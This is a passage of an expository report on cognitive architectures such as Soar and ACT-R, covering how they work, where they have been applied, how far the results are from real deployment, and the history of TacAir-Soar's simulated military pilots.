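# Cognitive architectures for general intelligence: real-world uses and the gap between controlled tests and deployment

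## What a cognitive architecture is and what counts as deployment

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of mechanisms (memories, ways of learning, a way of choosing the next action) designed for many different tasks, once someone adds the knowledge each task needs. The idea belongs to both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology. The two best-known examples, ACT-R and Soar, date from the late 1970s and early 1980s. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) put the total number of architectures at roughly three hundred. They reviewed 84 that had working code and at least one practical application, 49 of which they counted as still active.

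Researchers have used cognitive architectures to reproduce psychology experiments, steer robots and game characters, and tutor schoolchildren. Some researchers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system competent across the range of tasks that people can do, including tasks it was not built for. How much this work reveals about the prospects for AGI depends partly on where the systems were used and for whom.

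### Fixed mechanisms, added knowledge

The case for building whole architectures goes back to Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1973 Newell complained that his colleagues were studying one small effect after another without combining the results, and summed up the problem as "You can't play 20 questions with nature and win." Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, trace the movement to this criticism. Newell's 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* proposed instead a single system that accounts for perception, thought and action together, since one mind does all three.

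The book's argument rests on the example of Soar. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, Newell (1992) says Soar had to account for quick reactions to a signal, typing from a text, reasoning with syllogisms, and the stages by which children come to understand a balance beam. He grants that it treats some of these in more depth than others, and he offers Soar as one of several candidates the field ought to try.

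Such a system is an architecture because it separates a fixed part from a part that changes. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, took this distinction from computing, where the same machine can keep inventories or play games depending on the program in its memory. Langley and colleagues instead compare it to a building, where the architecture includes the foundation and rooms but not the furniture. The fixed part does nothing useful alone. According to the Soar manual, the architecture cannot solve any problem until someone adds knowledge of how to act.

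Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird argued that if a cognitive architecture did its job perfectly, a person's goals, knowledge and situation would be enough to predict what the person does. The architecture becomes visible only where it falls short, as in slow responses, slips of the tongue and failures of memory. On this view, much of experimental psychology studies the architecture's limits.

Designers disagree about which abilities to build into the fixed architecture and which to leave to added knowledge. Soar, for instance, has no special machinery for language, so a Soar agent needs added knowledge to understand English. The fixed part also changes between versions. Soar started with one kind of permanent memory and one kind of learning. Its developers added separate memories for facts and past events, and more kinds of learning, because the original set proved too small when they tried Soar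 on varied tasks, as Soar's *Introduction* recounts.

*Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) objects that Newell had no adequate answer to the problems that sank psychology's grand theories of the 1930s, or to a newer one, "irrelevant specification". A program needs many details settled before it will run, and it is hard to say which of them belong to the theory. Applications raise a similar problem. When a Soar agent does something impressive, the credit might belong to Soar or to whoever wrote the agent's rules.

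### One decision in Soar

The Soar manual uses a toy problem, the blocks world, to show how Soar's parts work together. Three blocks, A, B and C, sit on a table, and the goal is to stack them with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. Soar represents the current situation in working memory as a collection of small facts, such as "A is on the table" and "A is clear" (nothing sits on it). It stores its knowledge of how to act as production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the contents of working memory.

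Soar then repeats a cycle. It first takes in new input from outside, though here there is none because the blocks exist only in memory. Next, every rule that matches fires. Some rules propose operators, which are candidate actions. With three clear blocks there are six operators, because each block could go on top of either of the other two. Other rules attach preferences to the candidates, marking one as better than another, as best, or as rejected. When no further rules match, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. The rules for applying that operator then fire. If the operator moves B onto C, they record that B has left the table, that it now sits on C, and that C is no longer clear. Last, Soar sends out any commands, which is when a robot's arm would move, and the cycle begins again.

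In the manual's version, the preferences rank all six opening moves equally, so Soar picks one at random and continues until another rule detects a finished tower.

If the programmer now deletes the preferences that make the moves equal, Soar's decision procedure cannot choose among the six candidates. Soar's developers call this an impasse. Soar then opens a substate, a second workspace whose only goal is to resolve the impasse. *Planning and Learning*, a part of the official Soar tutorial, demonstrates the usual method on a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, and its general-purpose rules would also work for the blocks. Soar copies the situation, tries one candidate on the copy, and evaluates the outcome. Moving B onto C leaves one step to the goal, while moving A onto B first would mean taking A off again before B could go onto C. The substate therefore returns a preference for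 moving B onto C, which breaks the tie, and Soar makes the move and discards the substate.

Besides ties, Soar can get stuck when no rule proposes an operator or when no rule can carry out the operator it has selected. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, gives the example of a robot with an operator for fetching things. No rule performs "fetch" directly, so in the substate Soar works through smaller operators, such as finding the object, going to it and picking it up. Each of these may lead to another impasse and substate, down to the level of individual movements.

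Soar can also learn from an impasse, through chunking. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that fired there to find which facts about the original situation the result depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. In the blocks world, the new rule would be roughly "if this tower is the goal, B and C are clear, and C is on the table, prefer moving B onto C." The next time the situation comes up, the rule fires immediately and the tie does not occur.

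How much such a rule covers depends on how well Soar generalises from a single case. The manual's chapter on chunking, *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, compares two versions of Soar running the same arithmetic program. Version 9.4 learned 1,263 rules containing specific digits, while version 9.6 learned 8 rules that used variables instead. Chunking is off by default, and Laird notes that Soar does not use it for decisions that rest on numerical estimates of reward, because the same reasoning might produce a different result another time.

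In this example, Soar supplied the rule matching, the decision procedure, the substate and the chunking, while the programmer supplied the notion of a block, the legal moves and the test for a finished tower. Soar does not interpret the labels, and according to the manual the blocks could just as well be chandeliers. Writing such task knowledge by hand, usually after interviewing experts, is called knowledge engineering. It takes only a few rules for three blocks but can be most of the work in a real application.

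ACT-R makes its choices differently. Only one production rule fires at a time, and ACT-R picks the one with the highest utility. As Langley and colleagues describe it, that is the value of the goal (G) times the rule's estimated probability of success (P), minus its expected cost in time (C), with some random noise added:

U = P × G − C + noise

If the goal is worth 20, a slow rule that works 80% of the time with a time penalty of 5 scores 11 (0.8 × 20 − 5), and a quick rule that works half the time with a penalty of 1 scores 9. The slow rule usually wins, but because of the noise the quick one is sometimes chosen, which is sensible in a system meant to behave like a person.

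### Three families and two aims

Surveys usually sort architectures into three families. Symbolic architectures store knowledge as explicit symbols and apply rules to it. Emergent architectures spread knowledge across networks of simple units, much as neural networks do, and have to acquire it through training. Hybrid architectures combine the two and are the largest group in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's sample. Surveys don't always agree on these labels. Some class Soar and ACT-R as symbolic and others as hybrid, since both attach numbers to their symbols, for example to track how recently a memory was used. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out in 2016 because they did not consider it a unified framework. Researchers have since extended the term "cognitive architecture" to language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to choose actions.

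A project's aim matters more than its family when judging its results. Some projects aim to model the human mind, and a good model makes the mistakes people make and takes longer on the things people find hard. Others aim to build an agent that can do many things well, and human-like mistakes count against that agent.

ACT-R belongs mainly to the first camp. Most publications on it report how closely a model matches people's reaction times and error rates, and later work ties its modules to areas of the brain. Soar leans towards the second. In *Soar*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) gave the ultimate goal as a system capable of general intelligent behaviour, and Laird, who has worked on Soar for four decades, still describes its main focus as AI agents. But Soar has also belonged to the first camp, as shown by the title of a primer, *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for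 Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996).

Two newer systems, LIDA and Sigma, also combine the aims. LIDA's builders want general intelligence, and they draw on global workspace theory, a psychological account of attention and consciousness. Sigma is a later project of Paul Rosenbloom, who helped create Soar. NARS, a reasoning system, and OpenCog, a software project based on a design called CogPrime, aim at general intelligence with little interest in matching experiments on people. Kotseruba and Tsotsos list these four, along with Soar and ACT-R, as explicitly pursuing AGI. That description fits ACT-R a little awkwardly, given what its users mostly publish. It may be more useful to define an AGI-oriented architecture more narrowly, as one whose builders aim at general intelligence and not only at modelling experiments on people.

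### Five settings, from the laboratory to routine use

Strictly speaking, people deploy an agent built in an architecture, not the architecture itself, and the two can differ a lot. Kotseruba and Tsotsos warn that an agent often shows only some of its architecture's theoretical abilities, and may have others that the architecture lacks. Their example is Rosie, a Soar agent that learns new tasks from instructions in ordinary English. Rosie can perceive the world through physical sensors, although Soar itself has no perceptual system for them.

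In this report, deployment means routine use of a system by people who did not build it, for their own purposes. Most results fall well short of this. Five settings, ordered by how much control the builders give up, show how far a result is from deployment.

1. Replication of a laboratory experiment, or a toy problem. The builders choose the task, the inputs and the measure of success. Laird describes a Soar model of the Remote Associates Test, in which people see three words ("swiss", "cake", "cottage") and must find a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). The best version matched how hard people found each problem almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98.

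2. Simulation. The situation changes as the system acts, but it changes according to a program. In a simulated building, Rosie has learned to patrol rooms, clean up, and raise the alarm if there is a (simulated) fire.

3. Supervised robot or staged demonstration. Sensors and motors are physical, and the builders are close by. Rosie has run on several mobile robots and a desktop arm, and has learned navigation and delivery tasks that way. Laird is frank that without a person guiding it closely, Rosie does not get very far.

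4. Operational pilot. The system does its intended job for real users, for a limited time and with its builders on hand. The nearest early case is a mobile robot that ran on PRODIGY, a planning architecture of the 1980s and 1990s. Users could send it requests while it was already busy with others, so the builders no longer set the schedule. It is a borderline case, since the robot was still a research project.

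5. Routine use by outsiders. Tutoring programs based on ACT-R are the clearest example. By the time of the National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), they were teaching mathematics and programming in many schools, including the US military's schools for the children of its personnel in Germany.

The first three are controlled settings, in which the developers choose the conditions. The fourth is the first to involve other people's purposes.

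This scale ranks systems by who uses them and on what terms. A system can have real users even if its environment is simulated. Laird mentions a Soar agent for Liar's Dice, a bluffing game in which players bid on dice they cannot see. It was available for many years as an iPhone app, so it had real users with their own purposes, although the dice existed only in software. TacAir-Soar, a set of simulated pilots for military training exercises, is a larger example. The customer's work takes place in the simulation, so the system is in real use.

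People outside the project have found a system in that position worth using, but this is much weaker evidence that it can handle the physical world, because a simulation can remove the hardest part of perception. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that more than half of the architectures they reviewed use simulated visual input instead of a camera, and such input generally consists of ready-made labels, shapes and coordinates. By contrast, a robot moving down a corridor with its builders walking behind it operates in a real environment but has no customers.

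Moving up the scale can also change the agent. The research version of the Liar's Dice player improved its play through reinforcement learning, which adjusts choices according to reward, but the version on people's phones did not learn.

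## Where cognitive architectures have been applied

Kotseruba and Tsotsos have made the broadest count so far of projects that use cognitive architectures. Their survey, posted in 2016 and revised in January 2018, lists more than 900 projects across 84 architectures. More than a third of the projects reproduce psychology experiments, and nearly a quarter involve robots. Most of the architectures are research tools, and very few come from outside universities.

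### How the survey counted

Kotseruba and Tsotsos began their survey with 17 sources (earlier surveys, online catalogues and Google Scholar results) that together named 195 architectures. A few, including ACT-R, Soar and LIDA, appeared in most of the sources, while the rest usually had only a short entry in an online catalogue. The survey aimed to look beyond the best-known architectures.

To make the survey's final list, an architecture needed working code, several peer-reviewed papers and practical uses that went beyond a simple illustration. It also needed some way to perceive, attend, remember, learn and choose actions. The survey relaxed some of these conditions for young projects, and it left out large-scale brain simulations, many of which have no practical applications.

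The survey then sorted the projects found in publications on each architecture into ten categories: psychological experiments, robotics, human performance modelling, games and puzzles, language processing, interaction with robots and computers, categorisation and clustering, computer vision, virtual agents, and miscellaneous. A project can belong to more than one category, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. For example, a Soar agent that plays board games with a robotic arm counts under both robotics and games.

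"Practical application" has a loose meaning here. It includes a program that reproduces a memory experiment, even though nobody outside the laboratory would use it. The list also excludes architectures with no applications, so the 84 on it are probably more practical as a group than the roughly three hundred thought to exist.

### Experiments, datasets and games

By the survey's proportions, more than 300 of the projects model psychology experiments. ACT-R researchers, for example, modelled how lack of sleep reduces attention in a task where a person watches one spot on a screen and has to react. ARCADIA, an architecture devoted to attention, reproduces inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one thing miss another in plain view. When a model's results resemble people's, its builders take this as a sign that the architecture works somewhat like the mind. Nearly all of this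 work falls in setting 1, the laboratory.

These results are hard to combine because the architectures rarely attempt the same experiment. The only task several of them share is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between rods, and the modellers compared their programs with different sets of human data. We therefore can't tell from three hundred replications which architecture best explains the mind. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also point out that a replication usually tests one narrow aspect of an ability against a few data points, and conclude that it reveals little about what the system could do outside the laboratory.

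Work on categorisation and computer vision is also mostly done in the laboratory. Much of it uses two emergent architectures, ART (adaptive resonance theory) and HTM (hierarchical temporal memory). Researchers have run ART on Netflix's film ratings and on a standard set of diabetes records, and HTM on handwriting and on demand for taxis. These are mostly tests on data that the researchers chose. According to the survey, people use both systems in this work as sophisticated neural networks, so the results are little evidence of whether a whole architecture, with its memories and its way of choosing actions, works well.

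Some exceptions have paying customers. Grok, a commercial product that monitors computer systems for faults, is based on HTM. A system for storing two- and three-dimensional designs of parts is based on ART networks. Its developers built it for Boeing, so it is at least a candidate for setting 4, the operational pilot, and it may have been in routine use.

Game applications range from setting 1 to setting 2 (simulation). In the 1980s, Soar's developers used tic-tac-toe and the Eight Puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, to demonstrate reasoning and learning. In later projects, Soar agents played versions of Super Mario and Frogger, and several research groups used the Pogamut architecture to build characters for the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. Winning was often not the main goal. The BotPrize contest, for instance, judged computer-controlled players on whether they could pass for human.

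Testing agents in video games is cheaper than testing them on robots, and nothing breaks when the agent makes a mistake. Video games are also harder than board games, since the agent has to respond in time. The Liar's Dice app reached players who had no interest in the research, but very few of the video game agents did.

### Stand-ins for people

Human performance modelling is a more practical use of cognitive architectures. Engineers designing a cockpit or control room may have too many possible designs to test each with real crews, so they test them with a computer model of the crew instead. The survey lists models of Apache helicopter crews' workload, pilots' taxiing errors, and 911 dispatchers answering calls.

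Five specialised architectures dominate the applied work: OMAR, APEX, COGNET, MIDAS and IMPRINT. The survey lists none of them among the systems aimed at AGI. Soar has been used to build TacAir-Soar, which simulates pilots for military exercises.

On this scale, such a model counts as a simulation if its developers run it for a one-off study, and as a deployment if a design office consults it routinely. The survey's entries are mostly a line long and don't separate the two cases, so this category may contain more real use than it appears to.

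Cognitive architectures have been used to build virtual agents, which are simulated characters, for military and civilian purposes. Military examples include agents for peacekeeping training and two scenarios built in the CoJACK architecture, one with soldiers in a tank battle and one with a suicide bomber. A civilian project, Novamente, taught a virtual dog to play fetch. Most of these are simulations whose developers set the conditions.

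*Human Trials* is a virtual-reality drama in which a human participant performs alongside several synthetic characters that run on an architecture called GLAIR. It is harder to classify because the characters exist in software, but the person has come to take part in a play, which makes the project somewhat like an operational pilot.

### Robots and conversation

Somewhat more than 200 projects are in robotics, and most belong in setting 3, the supervised robot or staged demonstration. Much of the work was on navigation and obstacle avoidance, including on an unmanned boat controlled by the CARACaS architecture. Early projects often had robots fetch and carry objects. One robot collected rubbish and another collected soda cans, both in surroundings their builders had not mapped in advance.

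Later projects tended to study finding an object and picking it up as separate problems, and their builders usually simplified both. Robots looked for a red ball, a soda can or an object with a barcode stuck to it, and one robot practised its grip on plush toys because soft things are easier to hold. A few tests were more realistic. A robot running an architecture called CoSy found a particular book on a cluttered shelf, and other projects have had robots act as salesmen or help with medical assessments.

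In this part of the survey, only RCS, a control architecture from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has industrial applications.

Projects on human-robot interaction are mostly staged demonstrations too. In one, researchers used ACT-R to give a mobile robot a simple model of its human partner's beliefs. The two were told to patrol the south side of a building, then told to patrol the west side instead. When the person set off south anyway, the robot inferred that she had forgotten the change and reminded her. However, the researchers had written the scenario so that forgetting was the natural explanation.

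The robots could follow only limited commands. One responded to single vowels, each standing for a direction. Others took instructions in ordinary English, usually with a fixed form and a small vocabulary. Kotseruba and Tsotsos judged that none of the systems was capable of full autonomy. The same category includes advisers for human experts, such as Disciple, which helps intelligence analysts weigh evidence. Such advisers could reach an operational pilot or better if analysts adopted them for their own work.

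Language projects had similar limits. CoSy could hold a conversation about the colours and shapes of objects on a table. The FORR architecture had a clearer practical use, helping a telephone system take orders for books from a public library. It made the speech recognition more robust. Like most such projects, the system relied on ready-made speech software. These demonstrations predate large language models, so they are out of date as evidence of what computers can do with language, but they still show what the architectures contributed at the time.

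### Narrow areas, controlled conditions

Kotseruba and Tsotsos concluded that cognitive architectures, explicitly including those that aim at AGI, "have practical achievements only in several distinct areas and in highly controlled environments." They attributed these limits partly to weak perception and overly easy tests, and noted that researchers had been calling for more realistic tests since the early 1990s.

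This is a judgement from wide reading, because the survey does not record how controlled each project was, and placing a project on a scale of settings from a one-line description involves some guesswork. Still, the largest category is laboratory replications, and the next largest is mostly robots with their developers nearby. Even if many of the human performance models turned out to be in daily use, most of the 900 projects would still be in the first three settings.

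A reader who looked only at the proportions would miss the exceptions, which are the best evidence that architectures can be useful to outsiders. Tutoring software, the clearest case of routine use, has no category of its own among the ten, and TacAir-Soar gets a single sentence under human performance modelling.

Use by outsiders can also mean that other researchers build their own agents with an architecture or that people rely on a finished agent. The survey names ACT-R, Soar, ART, HTM and Pogamut as architectures that many researchers beyond the original team have taken up. That is a real achievement for research software, but it does not mean that anyone relies on a finished agent.

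### What the counts leave out

Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey counts every project equally, whether it is a fleet of simulated pilots or a robot that finds a red ball. They warn that their charts record only whether an ability exists, not how far it extends or whether it comes from the architecture or from code written for a particular project, and they discourage readers from ranking architectures on this basis. *Towards a cognitive architecture to enable natural language interaction* (2025), a paper about robots that learn tasks together with a person, similarly criticises the survey for not analysing how capable or usable the architectures are for human-robot interaction.

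Soar has played Frogger, controlled robots and flown simulated aircraft, but it did so through separate programs, each with its own knowledge. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that most architectures in their survey likewise could not reuse what they had gained on one task for the next. Each new skill came with a separate model, its own settings or its own knowledge base. Kotseruba and Tsotsos name one exception, SPA, a brain-inspired architecture that can perform eight unrelated tasks without anyone resetting it.

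This is the most important limit of the count for AGI. The average of about eleven projects per architecture shows that people can build many things with the same mechanisms, but a general intelligence would have to do many things itself.

The survey also depends on published work. Companies have little reason to describe working products in journals, and armed forces may have good reason not to, so the survey probably misses some deployments. It could also make the architectures look more successful than they are, because researchers seldom write papers about failed demonstrations. Both problems are difficult to check because only a third of the architectures came with public code.

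And the count stops at about 2017. It includes almost no deep learning, and it predates agents built on large language models altogether.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the count of applications on the same scale. Kotseruba and Tsotsos, who made the original count, have come closest with *The Computational Evolution of Cognitive Architectures* (2025). The book draws on more than 3,000 publications, compared with about 2,500 in the earlier survey's bibliography, and has chapters on practical applications and on deep learning. However, it covers "more than eighty" architectures, so the set of architectures has hardly changed.

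Estimates of the number of cognitive architectures have changed little. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) puts it at more than 300, close to the 2016 estimate, perhaps only because later authors cite earlier ones. The paper divides the field into systems for narrow applications and systems that aim at AGI.

Several narrower reviews do look at how researchers tested their systems. The most thorough, *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025), searched 16 databases for architectures that record their own reasoning and use that record to improve, for instance to avoid repeating a mistake. It found about 35 such systems in 101 reports. Most of the experiments used simulated games, letter puzzles, arithmetic or story comprehension. In one, an architecture called MIDCA looked after plants on a ten-by-ten board, and in another it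 controlled a light switch.

Nolte and colleagues found only one experiment aimed at the real world, in which a robot played games at about the level of tic-tac-toe.

That closely fits the older pattern, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because many of the reports date from before 2018, so the two surveys partly describe the same work. The review also covers only one ability, remembering past episodes, so it includes Soar but not the military pilots built with it.

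Moral reasoning is another small area of application. Hajdas (2025), in *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?*, reviewed nine systems, each built on a different architecture. Seven ran only as computer simulations, some with a simple display so the researchers could follow them. In one of these, the agent's only decision was which of two coloured keys to fetch. Of the remaining two teams, one put its system into a physical robot, and the other built an animated character that could hold a conversation, which 64 people rated for how ethical, persuasive and engaging it was. The nine studies shared no benchmark. Hajdas concluded that architectures currently support only small-scale experiments in this area.

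Military use is where unpublished work would matter most. Loykens (2025), in *ACT-R in the military*, searched four databases for work on ACT-R in the US armed forces and got 44 results. After removing duplicates, irrelevant papers and three that were unobtainable, six remained, and they described four projects:

- a model of how an intelligence analyst rates a report, given how reliable the source is and how likely the content is to be true
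- a tutor for recognising friendly and hostile aircraft
- a tutor for steering ships, meant for a simulator that already trains naval officers
- a model of a person supervising two robots that look for explosives along a convoy's route

The analyst model is a laboratory replication, since it gave results similar to those of real analysts. The robot model is much the same. Volunteers played the supervisor through a computer interface, and the researchers then adjusted the model until its results came close to theirs. The two tutors were more likely to reach routine use, because the military already runs the training they would join. The ship tutor was supposed to take over some of an expert instructor's feedback, and its developers studied how experts divide their attention between the view outside and the ship's instruments. Loykens describes how the teams built these tutors and why they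 chose ACT-R, but not how many trainees used them.

Both reviews are bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology, and Loykens had nine weeks for the whole project. They are useful as spot checks, but six public papers aren't enough to measure how much the US military uses ACT-R. The available evidence mostly matches Kotseruba and Tsotsos's description of small tests, simulations, and a few training projects that might have gone further.

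Where language-model agents have been applied is still an open question, because the 2026 surveys did not track this. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older architectures with 42 recent systems, mechanism by mechanism. For example, it checks whether modern agents have anything like Soar's way of turning a solved impasse into a new rule. It does not rank the systems on a common test or record who uses them.

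In *The Testability Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the 59 most popular Python projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that describe themselves as cognitive architectures. They checked whether the program files named in each project's documentation exist. In 13 projects the documentation named no files. In 25 it named at least one missing file, though typically only about 8% of the files named in those projects were missing. The projects' version histories showed that 159 of the 186 missing files had never existed. Five older architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, had no missing files, but five is too few for a firm comparison.

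Kotseruba and Tsotsos could start their survey with peer-reviewed papers, but a new survey would also have to sort through projects whose documentation describes parts that nobody has written. Popularity would be a poor guide, since Chen and colleagues found no link between a project's GitHub stars (similar to likes) and the share of its files that were missing. They never ran any of the programs in their census, so they could not determine how many of the 59 work, or whether anyone besides the developers uses them.

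## The view that architectures succeed at bounded expert tasks

TacAir-Soar, a team of simulated military pilots, is the best evidence for the view that cognitive architectures already work. Its builders included John Laird of the University of Michigan and Randolph Jones, who wrote the first version. Jones and Paul Nielsen, another developer, later co-founded Soar Technology to move the pilots from research into military use.

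A task is bounded if someone could list its situations, goals and actions in advance. On this view, a cognitive architecture is worth using for a bounded task that also requires many skills at once in real time, if experts can explain what they know. This argument does not depend on architectures leading to AGI. Air combat fits well because pilots follow written doctrine, train for a known set of missions, and talk on the radio almost entirely about the mission.

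### Why the armed forces wanted simulated pilots

In the early 1990s DARPA, the US defence research agency, was planning simulated battles with about 50,000 vehicles, aircraft and other units. It could afford to put roughly 1,000 people in them, so software had to run the rest. Existing software could drive a tank from one point to another or fire on an enemy, but it needed a person for anything subtler, such as arranging several tanks on a hill so that they covered one another. Training that person took about six months, and a busy fight could easily overload them.

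Soar's developers proposed giving each simulated aircraft enough knowledge to operate on its own. Work on TacAir-Soar began in 1992 at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison argue in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* that this autonomy makes the aircraft more realistic in their behavior and easier to command. A commander can radio an order to the simulated pilot, as they would to a human one, without anyone having to work out the details at a control panel.

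This explains why the developers built in so many abilities at once. A program that was excellent at dogfights but could not follow a leader, take an order or find its way home would still have needed a person to supervise it. The program only had to resemble a human pilot closely enough that everyone else in the exercise would react to it as they would to a person.

### How a simulated pilot flies a mission

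Each pilot is a separate Soar agent, connected to a simulated aircraft through an imitation cockpit. The cockpit gives the agent the information a pilot would get from the radar, radio, instruments and view outside, but as numbers and labels. For example, the agent receives its altitude as the number 10,000 and never has to read a dial.

In the mid-1990s version, 50 such inputs described the agent's own aircraft and mission, and each aircraft it could see or pick up on radar added up to 13 more. The agent could send back 26 types of command to change speed or heading, adjust the radar, fire a missile or use the radio. The developers gave its sensors roughly the same limits as a real pilot's and ruled out turns too violent for a human body. They also built a mouse-driven version of the same cockpit. People could fly the aircraft effectively with it, which suggests that the inputs left out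 little a pilot needed.

Suppose two simulated F-14s are guarding an airfield and two MiG-29s are coming to drive them off. Before take-off, each pilot agent gets a briefing on its mission, its formation and its role as leader or supporting wingman. The agent holds the mission as a goal, and its rules break that goal into smaller ones.

The clearest account of this design concerns a later system, Helo-Soar, a simulated helicopter pilot that used an enhanced version of TacAir-Soar's method. *An Intelligent Synthetic Wingman for Army Rotary Wing Aircraft* (Jones, Wallace and Wessling, 2004) describes how the goal of attacking an area leads to goals such as moving into position and firing at a target. Some rules keep track of the goals, others interpret the situation, and the rest carry out actions.

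When a new aircraft appears on radar, the interpreting rules compare it with the agent's information about friendly and enemy positions, and may classify it as a threat. Further rules then calculate the angles and distances. The results can lead the agent to consider a suitable weapon or a new goal, such as evading the threat.

The agent can therefore drop what it is doing at almost any moment. In Soar, a proposal to act lasts only as long as the facts that support it remain true. Laird gives the example of a robot that proposes moving forward while its path is clear. When something blocks the path, the proposal disappears without the programmer having to write a rule to cancel it. Similarly, a pilot agent flying to a target can turn to evade a missile as soon as it needs to. The agent stores with its attack goal whether the attack has begun and whether the aircraft has reached its position,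 so it can resume the attack once the danger has passed.

A wingman must help attack the target while staying in formation with its leader. Soar picks one action at a time, so the agent switches between these goals, adjusting its heading at one moment and preparing a weapon at the next. Jones and his co-authors credit Soar with making this manageable, because it automatically checks which goals and conclusions still hold, and the goal hierarchy lets programmers work on one part of a very large set of rules without reading all of it. They admit that the parts never separate completely, because the same small goal often serves several larger ones.

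The simulated pilots exchange text messages over simulated radios. For human partners, a program called SoarSpeak turns speech into text and reads the agent's replies aloud. It cannot handle arbitrary English, but it has less to recognize because military aviators already use a standard set of short radio terms. In a 1998 demonstration, human controllers directed simulated fighters by voice without an operator in between, and Nielsen and colleagues report that a pilot new to the system needed about five minutes to learn the vocabulary.

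In another part of that demonstration, a human pilot's imprecise orders let his TacAir-Soar wingman wander out of sight. When he told it to turn to heading 270, it acknowledged the call, asked for an authentication code and kept flying as before. Its rules required this check for unfamiliar orders. The pilot gave the right code, and the wingman turned and rejoined him. The request was correct procedure, though a human wingman might well have recognised his voice.

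### Getting the knowledge out of experts

TacAir-Soar's rules came from military doctrine, other documents and interviews with experienced pilots. The developers linked the rules to the passages and interviews behind them, so a reviewer could trace the reason for a left turn back to its source. Experts also watched the agents fly and judged the results. After one exercise, the experts wanted to see how an agent interpreted its situation as well as the raw data it received, so the developers built a display that showed this information next to its decisions.

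Jones, O'Grady and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling and Integrating Cognitive Agents Within the Emerging Cyber Domain*, describe the interviewing in more detail, for a later project on computer attacks. The programmers and an expert work through increasingly complicated scenarios. Whenever the expert would make a decision, the programmers ask standard types of question until a loose explanation has become a list of conditions and an action.

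The method relies on experts being able to put their skill into words. Pilots can do this for much of tactical flying, because instructors have to explain it to students. They probably cannot explain how they spot a distant aircraft against cloud, but in TacAir-Soar the simulated cockpit does the spotting.

### From Europe to Arizona

The pilot agents first joined an operational exercise in November 1994, when a simulation called STOW-E connected 19 sites in the United States and Europe. They flew on all four days and shot down several people flying simulators. Missile batteries that the developers had not known about shot down some of the agents. The human pilots also did things nobody had planned for, so even in a bounded task it is hard to anticipate every situation.

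The largest test was the Synthetic Theater of War exercise in the autumn of 1997. TacAir-Soar flew every US fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise, making about 700 flights over 48 continuous hours. Dehncke and Brooks, in *Program Management of a Complex Simulation Program*, call it the largest training simulation ever to model individual vehicles. Dehncke managed the programme for DARPA, so this is the sponsor's view.

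Such a run is good evidence that TacAir-Soar could keep working for long periods and fly varied missions, since a pilot that could only dogfight would have been no use on most of the flights. It is weaker evidence of how well the system flew, because the developers had designed it for battles in which almost everything was simulated, and few people would have watched any one aircraft closely. Although the exercise served real training, DARPA ran it as a technology demonstration, which puts it closer to an operational trial than to routine use.

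RoadRunner '98, a five-day exercise in July 1998 centred on an Air Force research laboratory in Mesa, Arizona, gave fighter crews practice before deployment. The laboratory had only four crewed F-16 simulators, so TacAir-Soar supplied more F-16s for the attacking force. These flew over 200 sorties, mostly to bomb enemy airfields and knock out air defences. According to Nielsen and colleagues, nobody had used such agents as friendly aircraft so close to human crews before.

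Human trainees were supposed to escort the TacAir-Soar aircraft to their targets and hold off enemy fighters. On the first two days the trainees struggled, and the agents had to abandon their missions and fight, shooting down more aircraft than the trainees did. By the third day the two groups were shooting down about the same number, and by the end of the week the trainees were protecting them well enough that the agents almost always reached their targets.

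Nielsen and colleagues point out that the agents' early success was bad for the exercise, because aircraft that were supposed to be bombing airfields were busy chasing fighters. The change over the week suggests the trainees learned something, but it is hard to say how much came from practice with the simulators themselves. The comparison is also weak evidence of who was better at air combat, because the paper doesn't report how many aircraft were shot down, and people and agents had different jobs.

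The most-cited sign of TacAir-Soar's realism is a mistake by a pilot who had lost his leader in the confusion. He joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft and flew alongside it for some distance until a controller corrected him. Nielsen and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent was hard to tell from a person. It is suggestive, but the pilot was looking at a picture of an aircraft in the middle of a battle and was not trying to decide who was flying it. The agents' formation flying looked good, but the high-quality graphics at Mesa also revealed small, jerky corrections that more casual observers had missed.

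The three authors were not neutral. Nielsen was the company's president, Smoot worked at the laboratory as a contractor, and Dennison had advised the Air Force office that sponsored both events. However, the Air Force did ask for more, and the laboratory ran another two weeks of training in early 1999, in which TacAir-Soar also played the enemy. The laboratory hoped to hold such exercises every other month. When trainees shot down every planned opponent early, the organisers could send in a fast, high-flying reconnaissance aircraft to keep them busy.

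### What became of TacAir-Soar

*Automated intelligent pilots for combat flight simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that the system was deployed at two sites, the Mesa laboratory and a simulation laboratory at a naval air station in Virginia. The developers then adapted the system for other customers.

The US Navy wanted a trainer for the air traffic controllers on its large ships. Feldmann, Kollmorgen and Cavitt describe it in *BFTT AMN Application of STOW Technologies for Category 1 Naval Training*. The trainee speaks to someone in another compartment, who answers as the pilot and moves the aircraft on a screen. The Navy wanted at most three of these stand-ins to handle at least 34 aircraft, and the Soar agents were meant to take over part of their work.

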